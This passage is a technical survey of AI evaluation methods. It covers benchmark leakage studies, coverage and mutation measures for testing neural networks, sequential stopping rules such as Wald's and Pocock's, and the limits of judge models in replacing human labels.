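Test sets can also leak into training data, which is a separate problem from reuse. Developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, which may include the test questions and their answers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the common routes: copies of the benchmark's own files, articles that discuss its questions, practice material that resembles it, and deliberate inclusion to raise a score. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) adds that people quickly copy new benchmarks to other sites, which makes them hard to exclude from later training data.

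Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions in a benchmark and has also memorised the answers to a random 30% of all the questions. It will score 72%, because it gets all the memorised questions right and 60% of the rest. As with wrong labels, a larger test doesn't correct this. If the same share of questions has leaked, the expected score is the same for 1,000 questions as for 100,000.

Training on test questions can raise a model's score by a large amount. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), researchers trained small, older language models directly on public test questions. One scored 95.2% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, while the best model on the public leaderboard they used scored 80.9%.

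The evidence on how much leakage changes rankings is mixed. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared 47 public models on original questions and on reworded versions that test the same skill. A model that has memorised a question should do better on the original wording. The rankings on the two sets of questions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places.

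Xiao and Cheng checked that their method could detect leakage by applying it to models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions. On average, this training raised accuracy on the original questions by about 19 points relative to the reworded ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one such model fell 17 places in the ranking when the wording changed. The method misses models trained on the reworded questions, but a comparison with newly written questions detected them. The public models came from older families, such as Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5. Their rankings held because few had gained much more from leakage than the others. The largest exception, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, had an apparent advantage of about 16 points on the original GSM8K questions.

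*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), a study of newer models, found that leakage can be very uneven. The researchers tested four base models, which are language models not yet trained to be assistants, on 20 benchmarks. They gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the official answers. One continuation included a spelling mistake from the original.

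Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the HumanEval programming problems with their official solutions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. When the researchers counted every reproduced question as wrong, ERNIE's average score fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, moving it from first to last of the four models. DeepSeek's score fell by 1.5 points. This adjustment is harsh, since ERNIE could probably have solved some of those problems without having seen them. It may also miss some memorized answers, because a model may have memorized answers that it doesn't write out.

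The same study tested two coding agents on 89 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark. According to the research group Epoch AI, DeepSWE's creators wrote every task from scratch to limit leakage. After small changes to the requirements or starting code, one agent's success rate fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and the other's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The agents may have relied on familiarity with the original tasks, but the changes could also have made some tasks harder.

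### Problems that hidden questions don't solve

Outsiders often can't tell whether a model was trained on a test's questions. *Excess Separability* (2026) explains that searching for copied text requires the training data, which most developers don't publish. Another method is to look for test questions to which the model assigns unusually high probability, but in careful trials on large training sets it did little better than chance.

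*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five kinds of leakage and argues that keeping the questions private prevents only one of them, direct leakage. A private medical question may still come from a published case report in the training data. A forecasting question may concern an event whose outcome the model has already read about. A new word problem may follow such a familiar pattern that the model can answer it without the reasoning the problem is supposed to test. An agent may find the answer during the test, for example by searching the web or reading the history of a code repository.

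These problems need different remedies, such as questions about events after training ended, versions of existing questions with changed names and numbers, and test environments without web access. Adding private questions reduces the share of questions that have leaked directly, but only until the private ones become public too.

Developers may eventually have to stop using a benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company was abandoning this widely used set of programming tasks because of growing leakage. OpenAI had also examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later estimated in an audit that about 30% of the tasks in that benchmark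 were broken as well.

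## Experiments: coverage measures as a signal to stop testing neural networks

A benchmark score counts only right and wrong answers. Software engineers also judge a test set by how much of the program it runs. If the tests have run 600 of a program's 1,000 statements, they can't have revealed a fault in the other 400. Testers therefore often set a target, such as 90% of statements, and add tests until they reach it. A neural network needs a different coverage measure, because a single image usually runs all of its code.

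### Counting active neurons

Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed such a list in *DeepXplore* (2017). It consists of the network's neurons, the units that each compute a weighted sum and pass on a result. A neuron counts as covered once its output exceeds a threshold t on at least one test:

neuron coverage = (neurons with an output above t on at least one test) / (all neurons)

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats this as the counterpart of statement coverage in ordinary software.

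Consider a toy network whose input is two grey pixels with brightness a and b, each between 0 and 1. Its task is to detect whether they differ by more than 0.3. It has four neurons, and each outputs the value of its formula, or zero if that value is negative. The network answers yes if the outputs of neurons 1 and 2 add up to more than 0.5. With t = 0, two tests cover all four neurons:

| Test | Neuron 1: a − b | Neuron 2: b − a | Neuron 3: a + b − 1 | Neuron 4: 1 − a − b | Coverage so far |
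|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.9, b = 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 50% |
| a = 0.1, b = 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 | 100% |

The network is right on both tests, but it wrongly answers "no" whenever the pixels differ by 0.3 to 0.5, which happens 24% of the time if all brightness values are equally likely. Sekhon and Fleming observed the same problem in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019), where they could still find corner-case failures after neuron coverage had reached 100%.

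With t = 0.5, the same two tests would cover only neurons 1 and 2. The threshold matters as much in real networks. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) scaled each layer's outputs from 0 to 1 and measured the coverage that ordinary test images achieved on eight networks. Average coverage was 86% with a threshold of 0, 23% with 0.2, 5% with 0.5 and 1% with 0.75. A tester aiming for 80% coverage could therefore stop almost at once with a threshold of 0, but might never reach that target with 0.75.

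Coverage also varies between networks that do the same job. The 10,000 MNIST test images covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in the three digit-recognition networks that *DeepXplore* examined.

### Longer lists for larger networks

Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues introduced several finer measures in DeepGauge (2018), and *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines them. For k-multisection coverage, the tester records each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data, divides the range between them into k sections, and calculates the share of sections that the tests reach. Boundary coverage counts outputs outside the training range, and strong activation coverage counts only those above it. Top-k coverage is the share of neurons that were among the k most active in their layer on at least one test.

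These lists grow with the network. The smallest of Harel-Canada and colleagues' networks had 478 neurons and the largest had 563,210, so with 1,000 sections per neuron the largest would have 563 million sections to cover. Each image can reach only one section of each neuron, so covering every section takes at least 1,000 images for any network. How many more are needed depends on how many sections are hard to reach, and a larger network has more of them. Under coverage rules, the size of a test therefore depends on the size of the model, unlike in the formulas for random tests.

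The growth can be much faster for criteria based on modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which the aviation industry uses for its most critical software. To satisfy MC/DC, testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program acts only when A, B and C are all true, four of the eight possible combinations are enough: one with all three true, and three with a single condition false. For n conditions, testers typically need about n + 1 tests instead of 2^n.

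Sun, Huang and Kroening adapted MC/DC to networks in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018). A neuron in one layer takes the place of a condition, and a neuron in the next layer that of the decision. For sign-sign coverage, the tester looks for two inputs. Changing from one to the other must switch the first neuron on or off without switching any other neuron in its layer, and must also switch the second neuron. Two adjacent layers of 16 neurons each contain 256 such neuron pairs.

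*Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021) describes the goal more ambitiously, as observing every combination of active neurons in each pair of successive layers. Two layers of 16 neurons each have 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations, and each additional neuron doubles that number. Many of these combinations may be impossible, but a tester would have to prove that before excluding them.

The list for surprise adequacy, which Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed in 2018, doesn't have to grow with the network. The tester compares the outputs of a layer's neurons on a test input with their outputs on the training data. In the likelihood-based version, an input is surprising if similar outputs were rare in the training data. In the distance-based version, the tester finds the closest training example of the same class and divides the distance to it by the distance from that example to its closest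 neighbour in another class. If a test image is 3 units from the nearest 7 in the training data, and that 7 is 6 units from the nearest training image of another digit, the surprise is 0.5.

Surprise coverage divides the range of surprise values into sections, often 1,000, and measures the share that contain at least one test. A tester can use the same number of sections for a network of any size.

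### Whether higher coverage goes with more failures

Early support for these measures came from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. Adding them to a test set raised its coverage, which suggested that test sets with higher coverage were better at revealing failures. In a short, preliminary paper, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) objected that adversarial examples exist almost everywhere in the finely divided space that these measures define. They concluded that the failures found in high-coverage testing probably came from the deliberate search for mistakes rather than from the coverage.

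Another, simpler problem with the early evidence is that adding almost any images raises coverage. In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) started with 5,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which reached 58.5% multisection coverage on one network. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised coverage to 63.8%, but adding 5,000 ordinary images instead raised it to 64.5%.

Chen and colleagues therefore compared test sets of equal size. For nine pairs, each consisting of a dataset and a network, they built 500 test sets at each of three sizes, mixing ordinary and adversarial inputs in random proportions. They calculated the rank correlation between each set's coverage and its share of adversarial inputs. A correlation of 1 means the two always rise together, and 0 means they have no consistent relationship. The table shows results for sets of 1,000 images, with adversarial images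 from one widely used method.

| Dataset and network | Multisection coverage | Strong activation coverage | Likelihood-based surprise coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | −0.49 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | −0.24 | −0.01 | −0.16 |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.24 | 0.12 | −0.01 |

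Multisection coverage had a correlation of at least 0.4 in only one of the 29 combinations of network and attack, and a negative correlation in 13. Strong activation coverage did best of the measures that count neurons or sections, with five correlations of at least 0.4. Surprise coverage did well on five of the nine pairs, including two steering networks and a speech recogniser, but not on the harder image datasets.

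Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether raising coverage helps find failures. They altered sets of 100 images with two standard attack methods, adding a reward for spreading activity more evenly across the neurons. By varying the reward, they produced 2,095 test sets with different levels of coverage. Across eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds, they calculated 64 correlations between coverage and the share of altered images that the network got wrong. Only two were strong and positive, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images look less natural.

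The experiment's design may account for some of the negative correlations, because the reward competes with the attack. On average, 65% of attacks succeeded without the reward and 35% with the largest reward. The experiment is good evidence against generating tests by maximising neuron coverage, but weaker evidence about test sets assembled in other ways.

Other studies examined whether coverage is related to a network's quality. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 25 networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and retrained each one with three kinds of adversarial examples, giving 100 networks in total. They found that raising coverage did not help make a network more resistant to attacks. Results from *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues,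 2020) and from a later replication indicate that higher coverage doesn't always go with a better model.

Most of these experiments used adversarial images, which a post office's digit reader would seldom receive. The evidence from ordinary images is no more encouraging. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan et al., 2023) cites several studies that found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of ordinary inputs a network misclassified, even where the correlation was positive for adversarial inputs.

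### The case for coverage, and an improved measure

Coverage may be useful even if it correlates only weakly with failures. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* that covering a program is different from revealing its failures. A test set made up only of adversarial images would contain many failures but could leave most ordinary inputs untested, so a good coverage measure might rightly give it a low value. On this view, coverage measures shouldn't be judged against the share of failing inputs in a test set.

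Some measures also do better at other tasks. In *Can Coverage Criteria Guide Failure Discovery for Image Classifiers?*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested 11 measures on natural images, using six datasets and nine networks. Measures that follow paths through several neurons correlated highly with the variety of the test images. Surprise adequacy, boundary coverage and strong activation coverage helped to pick out images that the network was likely to get wrong. A tester could use these three kinds of measure to decide which images to examine first, without setting a coverage target. In *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues argue that their MC/DC-style criteria balance finding faults against the effort of generating tests.

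Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, accepted that earlier measures had little to do with the quality of a test set and proposed a replacement called neural coverage, or NLC. It measures how much the outputs of the neurons in each layer vary across the tests, both individually and together, then adds up the results for all layers. The tester doesn't have to choose a threshold or a number of sections.

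Kim and colleagues show why NLC can't provide a stopping rule. If two tests give outputs of 10 and −10 for a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the larger set has exercised the neuron at more values. Yuan and colleagues ignore any tests that lower the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In this example, the final value is 62.5 if the outputs of 5 and −5 come first, because all four tests count, and 100 if they come last. On ImageNet, shuffling the same images changed NLC by up to 10.4%. NLC also has no maximum, so there is no value at which a tester could call the testing complete.

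Surprise adequacy has no maximum, so two of the critics, Kim and Yoo, had set a lower and an upper limit in their own work on it and divided the range between the limits into sections. But the choice of limits can turn a positive correlation negative. When Chen and colleagues lowered the upper limit to exclude the most surprising 10% of inputs, the correlation fell from 0.91 to −0.21 on MNIST and from 0.68 to −0.86 on ResNet-20.

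### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing is another way to judge a test set. A tester makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with a small, deliberate change. A test set kills a mutant if at least one test passes on the original program but fails on the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

A tester can make mutants of a network by altering the training data or training program and retraining, or by directly changing a finished network, for example by shuffling some weights or disabling neurons. The second approach is much faster. For one small digit-recognition network, Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2023), in *TEASMA*, needed less than 49 minutes with mutants of the finished network and over 123 hours with retrained ones. But direct changes are less realistic because they don't imitate developers' mistakes.

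The mutation score also depends on how failures are counted. A test set might contain four digits, 3, 5, 3 and 7, all of which the original network classifies correctly. One mutant misclassifies the first two digits and another misclassifies all four. The usual method counts both mutants as killed, so the score is 100%. An alternative method counts the classes on which each mutant fails. The first mutant fails on two of the ten digit classes and the second on three, so the score is 5 out of 20, or 25%. The class-based score leaves more room to distinguish good test sets from mediocre ones.

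### Predicting what a test set will find

TEASMA is a method for predicting a test set's fault detection rate, the share of a network's known faults that the set would reveal. Several misread images may have the same cause, so Abbasishahkoo and colleagues group the network's mistakes on the training data by similar image features and treat each group as one fault. A test set detects a fault if it contains at least one misread image from that fault's group. The small digit network had 307 faults, and a network for ImageNet had 3,118.

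The tester then draws many subsets of different sizes from the training data and calculates each subset's fault detection rate and its mutation score or coverage value. The tester fits a curve to these results and uses it to predict a new test set's detection rate from its score, with a margin of error. The new images don't need labels at this stage, so the tester can avoid paying people to label an inadequate set.

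Abbasishahkoo and colleagues tried this on eight combinations of network and image dataset. Predictions based on the class-based mutation score followed the actual detection rates closely, with an R² of at least 0.94 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). The root-mean-square error averaged 9 percentage points, compared with 17 for distance-based surprise coverage and 18 for a measure based on coverage of combinations of image features. The mutation method took about five times as long as surprise coverage.

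The fitted curves also show that no single target suits every network. A mutation score of 0.8 corresponded to a fault detection rate of about 20% for one network and 80% for another. On two networks, test sets that found nearly all the known faults had reached less than 40% surprise coverage, so a tester who required 90% would have kept testing long after finding the last known fault.

Part of TEASMA's accuracy may come from the size of the test sets, since a larger set usually kills more mutants and contains more known failures. Chen and colleagues had held size constant to remove this effect, but Abbasishahkoo and colleagues deliberately varied it. They compared four measures but left out the simplest predictor, the number of images, so a tester can't tell from their results how much the mutants add to what size alone would predict.

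In the evaluation, the detection rate also counted only faults that had caused mistakes in training and that at least one image in the full test set could reveal. If a stray pen stroke makes a network read a 1 as a 7, but no such stroke appears in the training data, a test set could have a predicted detection rate of 100% and still miss the problem. TEASMA also assumes that the training and test images follow similar distributions.

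Comparing all these measures has been laborious because researchers released them as separate programs with different requirements. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) provided the tool DNNCov for six kinds of structural coverage. *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) combines neuron coverage and its variants with surprise adequacy, coverage of image features, coverage of the boundaries between classes, and both kinds of mutation testing. It stores intermediate results, such as mutants, so that a tester can reuse them for the next test set. The paper describes how the software works. It gives no figures on how well any measure predicts failures, but the tool makes that comparison easier to run.

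### What a coverage target can justify

A low coverage figure can be useful. If no test has activated a group of neurons, the tester knows that part of the network is untested and can look for realistic inputs that activate it. Such inputs may not exist, and Kim and colleagues note that 100% coverage is seldom practical even for ordinary software, because some coverage targets are unreachable.

Reaching a coverage target shows only that the tests have exercised that share of the items being counted. Goldman and Tsotsos warn that high neuron coverage may just mean that the test set has the same biases as the training set. A network trained only on centred digits may have no neurons that respond specifically to off-centre ones, so centred test images could activate every neuron without showing how the network handles a digit in the corner.

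The target may also be too easy to reach. Under one measure of variety, Kim and colleagues needed only 40 images to represent the CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000. Forty images are far too few to measure an error rate of a few per cent. A tester can't estimate the error rate from images chosen to raise coverage, just as they can't from staged corner cases.

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* still lists the relationship between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem. Until researchers establish that relationship for the network being tested, a tester can use coverage to suggest further inputs, but needs a separate random test to decide whether the error rate is acceptable. For the toy network with two pixels, two tests gave full coverage without exposing the fault, whereas 17 random tests would have a 99% chance of exposing it.

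## Experiments: tests that stop as soon as the answer is clear

A random test can sometimes stop before it reaches its planned size. If a digit model misreads 30 of the first 100 images, the tester already knows that the model's error rate is well above 4% and can skip the other 9,900. A sequential test checks results as they arrive and stops once the answer is clear. It needs stricter thresholds than a fixed-size test, because each extra check raises the risk of stopping on a result that looks convincing only by chance.

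### How repeated checks mislead

Suppose two digit models are equally good, and a tester compares them after 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 images. At each look, the tester applies an ordinary significance test at the 5% level and stops if one model is significantly ahead. Any single look has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one false alarm in the five looks is about 14%, nearly three times the rate the tester intended. The chance would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, if the five looks used separate images. It is lower here because each look includes all the earlier images, so the results tend to agree.

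The false-alarm rate rises with the number of looks at the data. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes a calculation in which ten looks raised it from 5% to nearly 20%. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments, notes that a tester who checks after every observation and has unlimited data will eventually find a significant difference even if none exists. In its simulations, the false-alarm rate was more than double the intended rate at 10,000 observations.

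### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Abraham Wald's method, which manufacturers used for quality control during the Second World War, starts with two error rates, one acceptable and one unacceptable. After each test, the tester divides the probability of all the results so far at the unacceptable rate by their probability at the acceptable rate.

In this example, a 4% error rate is acceptable and an 8% error rate is unacceptable. The tester tracks the ratio of the probability of the results so far at 8% to their probability at 4%. The ratio starts at 1. Each misread digit doubles it, because a mistake is twice as likely at 8%. Each correct reading multiplies it by 0.92/0.96, or about 0.958, because a correct reading is slightly less likely at 8%. The tester rejects the model if the ratio reaches 19 and accepts it if the ratio falls to 1/19.

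Here is a run in which the model misreads the 30th and 75th digits:

| Digits tested | Latest results | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 29 correct | 0.29 |
| 30 | First mistake | 0.58 |
| 74 | 44 more correct | 0.089 |
| 75 | Second mistake | 0.18 |
| 104 | 29 more correct | 0.052: accept |

A fixed-size test with the same error probabilities would need about 370 digits. The sequential test needs roughly 200 on average if the model's true error rate is 4% or 8%. It accepts a model after 70 digits if the model has made no mistakes, and rejects it after five if the model has misread them all.

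The limits of 19 and 1/19 keep the chance of each kind of wrong decision to about 5%. Any series of results that ends in rejection is at least 19 times as likely from an 8% model as from a 4% model. The 8% model's chance of rejection can't exceed 100%, so the 4% model's can't exceed 1/19. The same argument limits the chance of accepting an 8% model.

A model with an error rate of about 6% takes longer to test, because neither 4% nor 8% explains its results much better than the other. The test then needs more than 300 digits on average, and some runs need well over 370. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* says that in such cases the test may never end, and suggests this as a reason medical researchers seldom adopted it. With independent tests, the ratio is certain to reach one of the limits eventually, but the test has no maximum length that a tester could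 plan for.

### A fixed number of looks

Group sequential tests avoid this problem by setting the number of looks in advance. Stuart Pocock's 1977 version applies the same stricter threshold at every look. An ordinary test at the 5% level requires a gap of 1.96 standard errors. With five equally spaced looks, Pocock's test requires 2.41, which corresponds to a 1.6% significance level at each look.

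To find the constant, a statistician assumes that the two models are equally good and calculates the chance that the gap exceeds a trial threshold at any of the five looks. The calculation must allow for the overlap in data between looks. For example, the standardised gaps at the first and fourth looks have a correlation of 0.5, because the first look uses a quarter of the fourth look's data. The statistician then adjusts the threshold until the chance of a false alarm across all five looks is 5%.

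The stricter threshold increases the maximum length of the test. In the earlier example of two models with error rates of 4% and 5% and independent mistakes, an ordinary test needs about 6,700 items. With Pocock's five looks, the tester must be ready to run about 8,200 items but will stop after about 5,300 on average.

O'Brien and Fleming's design distributes the risk of a false alarm differently, with thresholds that are very strict at first and close to the ordinary one at the end. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) describes Wang and Tsiatis's family of tests, which ranges from this design to Pocock's. If the tester can't schedule the looks in advance, a spending function can set how much of the 5% to use up as data accumulate. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) traces this approach to Lan and DeMets. *Multiple Hypothesis Tests Controlling Generalized Error Rates for Sequential Data*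 (2014) points out that neither Pocock's test nor O'Brien and Fleming's stops early to conclude that there is no difference. A test of two equally good models will therefore usually run to the last look unless the tester adds a rule for that case.

### Betting against an error rate

A confidence sequence lets the tester check the estimate after every result. It is a series of confidence intervals, one for each sample size, and there is a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The tester can stop at any point, for any reason, and report the current interval.

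One way to build a confidence sequence is to treat testing as gambling. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that a digit model's error rate is 4%. If that claim were true, a fair bet that the model will misread the next digit would pay 24 to 1. A gambler who stakes 1/24 of the money on each such bet doubles it when the model makes a mistake and keeps 95.8% of it when the model is right. These are the same multipliers as in Wald's test.

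If the claim is true, the game is fair and the gambler can't make money on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most one in 20. Reaching $20 is therefore strong evidence against the claim, however many digits it took.

In *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) developed this idea into confidence sequences for any score with known limits. The tester uses the same test results to run a separate game against every possible average score. The tester rules out a value once the gambler betting against it reaches $20, and the remaining values form the current interval.

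Being able to stop at any time makes the interval wider. If a model has misread 40 of 1,000 digits, an ordinary 95% interval for its error rate runs from about 3.0% to 5.4%. A simple betting strategy, which divides the first dollar equally among bets on every possible error rate, gives an interval of 2.1% to 6.8%.

### Six stopping rules on 206 models

Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, tried sequential testing on the records of 206 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The models had already answered about 14,400 questions from six datasets, so the researchers could replay the results and see where a test with Pocock's thresholds would have stopped. They describe six rules:

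| Rule | The tester stops when |
|---|---|
| Efficacy | One model is significantly better |
| Equivalence | The difference lies within a margin too small to matter |
| Precision | The confidence interval is narrow enough |
| Threshold crossing | The score is clearly above or below a required level |
| Futility | A worthwhile difference has become unlikely |
| Diminishing returns | More questions would hardly narrow the interval |

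The precision rule used 20% of the questions to reach a margin of ±2.5 points, about 30% to reach ±2, and about half to reach ±1.5. Most of this reduction comes from accepting a less precise answer. A fixed test of the same size would be at least as precise, but to choose that size the tester would have to know beforehand how variable the scores are.

The diminishing-returns rule saved 44% of the questions and widened the margin by only 0.132 points, or about a tenth. If all the questions counted equally, cutting 44% of them would have widened the margin by a third. The overall score is a plain average of the six datasets, so the largest, MMBench, contributes only a sixth of the score even though it supplies about half the questions. Extra MMBench questions can't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the smaller datasets. Arviv and colleagues therefore recommend enlarging the smallest and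 most variable datasets. The rule would probably save less on a benchmark with better-balanced datasets.

The researchers also compared 1,000 pairs drawn from the 50 best models. When the gap was over two points, the efficacy rule usually saved at least 60% of the questions. For about a quarter of the pairs, the gap was under 1.2 points, and the test typically ran to the end without a significant result. A tester who treated differences within two points as equivalent could stop much sooner on models with nearly equal scores.

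The sequential test separated 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 questions. But it could use all 14,400 questions on a difficult pair, so the higher percentage doesn't show that it got more information from each question. Arviv and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed-size method is more powerful for the same number of questions. Its disadvantage is that a tester who chooses 1,200 questions in advance may find that they were too few.

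### Reading a score from a stopped test

A test that stops early for a significant difference tends to overestimate that difference. For the earlier models with error rates of 4% and 5%, the standard error of the gap is about 0.93 points at a first look after 1,000 items, so Pocock's rule stops the test only if the measured gap is at least 2.2 points. Every test that stops at this look with the better model ahead therefore reports more than twice the true difference of one point. To avoid misleading readers, a report needs to give the stopping rule and an interval that allows for it, as well as the measured gap.

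Scores from tests that stop early are also harder to reproduce. Arviv and colleagues note that a different random order of questions can lead to a different stopping point. Two models on the same leaderboard may then have answered different questions, and a different number of them. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on more efficient evaluation of language models, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) recommend keeping a complete log of the test. They add that testing in stages can take longer overall, since the tester has to wait for the results of one batch before deciding on the next. When models perform similarly, a sequential test may save hardly any questions to make up for the delay.

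### Smaller benchmarks

Testers can also use fewer questions by picking a small subset that gives nearly the same score as the whole benchmark. Ling and colleagues call this benchmark compression. They report that fewer than 20% of the questions were enough on several widely used benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU.

Many of these methods rely on the results of earlier models. If nearly every model that failed question 12 also failed question 40, the tester can ask just one of them and count it twice. But a new kind of model may solve question 12 and fail question 40. Ling and colleagues warn that subsets chosen from past results may work less well on new model families and on much more capable models. Random samples can then do as well as more complicated selections. They conclude that no compression ratio is safe for every benchmark, and that even a subset that preserves the overall ranking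 can reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses past records to predict the chance that a new model will answer each question correctly. The tester starts from the average prediction and corrects it with the model's actual answers, weighting each correction in inverse proportion to the question's chance of selection. These corrections keep the confidence sequence valid even if the new model is unusual, though poor predictions make the interval shrink more slowly.

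Concentrating on the most informative questions can backfire. A question with a tenth of the usual chance of selection gets ten times the usual weight, so one surprising answer could bankrupt a gambler who bets heavily. The gambler has to keep every bet small in case that question comes up, and small bets make the interval narrow slowly.

In Hsu and Shekhar's experiments on simulated models, no way of choosing questions was best in every setting. Choosing them uniformly at random was competitive in all settings with the betting method. Models that differed more from the earlier ones generally took longer to measure. A tester measuring an unfamiliar kind of model may gain little from anything more elaborate than a random order and a valid stopping rule.

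### Weighing labels against failures

*AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a stopping rule for testers who want to find mistakes. If each label costs c and each mistake found is worth v, another label is worth buying if its chance of revealing a mistake is greater than c/v. For example, if a label costs $1 and finding a mistake is worth $20, the tester should stop when that chance falls to 5%.

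This works only if the chance of finding a mistake falls as testing goes on. So AdaStop first labels the images on which the network is least certain, because the network is most likely to misclassify those. It then estimates the current rate of mistakes from the latest 20 labels.

On one CIFAR-10 network, the method labelled 23.5% of the 10,000 images and found 945 of the 1,196 mistakes. At the assumed prices, the mistakes found were worth $16,552 more than the labels cost, compared with $13,920 for labelling all the images. Across three datasets and four types of network, the method found 65% to 84% of the mistakes with 9% to 30% of the labels.

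Even so, the method stopped too early by its own standard. A simpler rule, which stops after 50 correct answers in a row, used about 940 more labels on the same network and found about 133 more mistakes. About 14% of the extra labels revealed mistakes, well above the 5% needed to break even, and the net value rose to $18,272.

Twenty labels are too few to estimate a rate near 5%. One mistake in 20 is exactly 5%, so the estimate falls below 5% only if there are no mistakes. This also explains why Shen and colleagues got the same stopping point for every threshold from 1% to 5%, though they attribute it to sharp drops in the rate of mistakes. Even at a true rate of 14%, any given 20 labels have about a 5% chance of containing no mistakes. A window of ten labels did much worse, finding just 30% of the mistakes.

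The calculation assumes that finding any mistake is worth the same amount. If finding a dangerous failure is worth $1 million and a label costs $1, the break-even rate is one in a million, and the tester can't tell from a short run of labels whether the rate has fallen that low. The tester also can't use the labelled images to estimate the error rate, as was true of images chosen to raise coverage.

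### How many human labels a judge model can replace

Testers can also use fewer human labels by having a judge model grade most of the answers and correcting its bias with a random sample of human grades, as Arawjo recommends.

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved a limit on how many human labels the judge can replace. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's grades and the correct ones. Even with unlimited judge grades and the best possible correction, the tester still needs 1 − ρ² times as many human labels as a test without a judge. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can replace at most half of the human labels.

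For example, suppose a model and its judge each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. In the most useful case, the judge is right on every question the model gets wrong, so it flags all the model's mistakes. But the judge is wrong on another 10% of the questions, so it flags just as many correct answers. Only half of the flagged answers are wrong, and people have to find out which. The remaining variance is 0.05, compared with 0.09 without the judge, so the tester still needs about 56% as many human labels.

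Dorner and colleagues rarely saved more than half of the human labels in their experiments, and did so only when leading models judged much weaker ones. Human labels are still the main cost of testing a new model that is better than any available judge.

Using a weaker judge without human labels can reverse a ranking. If several models correctly answer every yes-or-no question the judge gets right, plus some it gets wrong, the best model disagrees with the judge most often and receives the lowest score. A judge with high average accuracy can still misrank models. Llama-3-70B answered 79% of the MMLU exam questions correctly, but using its answers as the key substantially changed the order of the ten leading models.

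### Checking each update

*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) combines betting with a judge model to decide, with few human labels, whether an updated language model is better than, worse than or about the same as the old version. Each question scores 1 if only the new version is right, −1 if only the old one is, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the change in accuracy. If both versions give the same final answer, the score is 0 and the question needs no human label.

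Suppose the developer treats changes of up to five points as negligible. Four gamblers bet on the same labels, each against a different claim:

- The change is at most +5 points. Rejecting this claim shows that the update is an improvement.
- The change is at least −5 points. Rejecting this claim shows that the update made the model worse.
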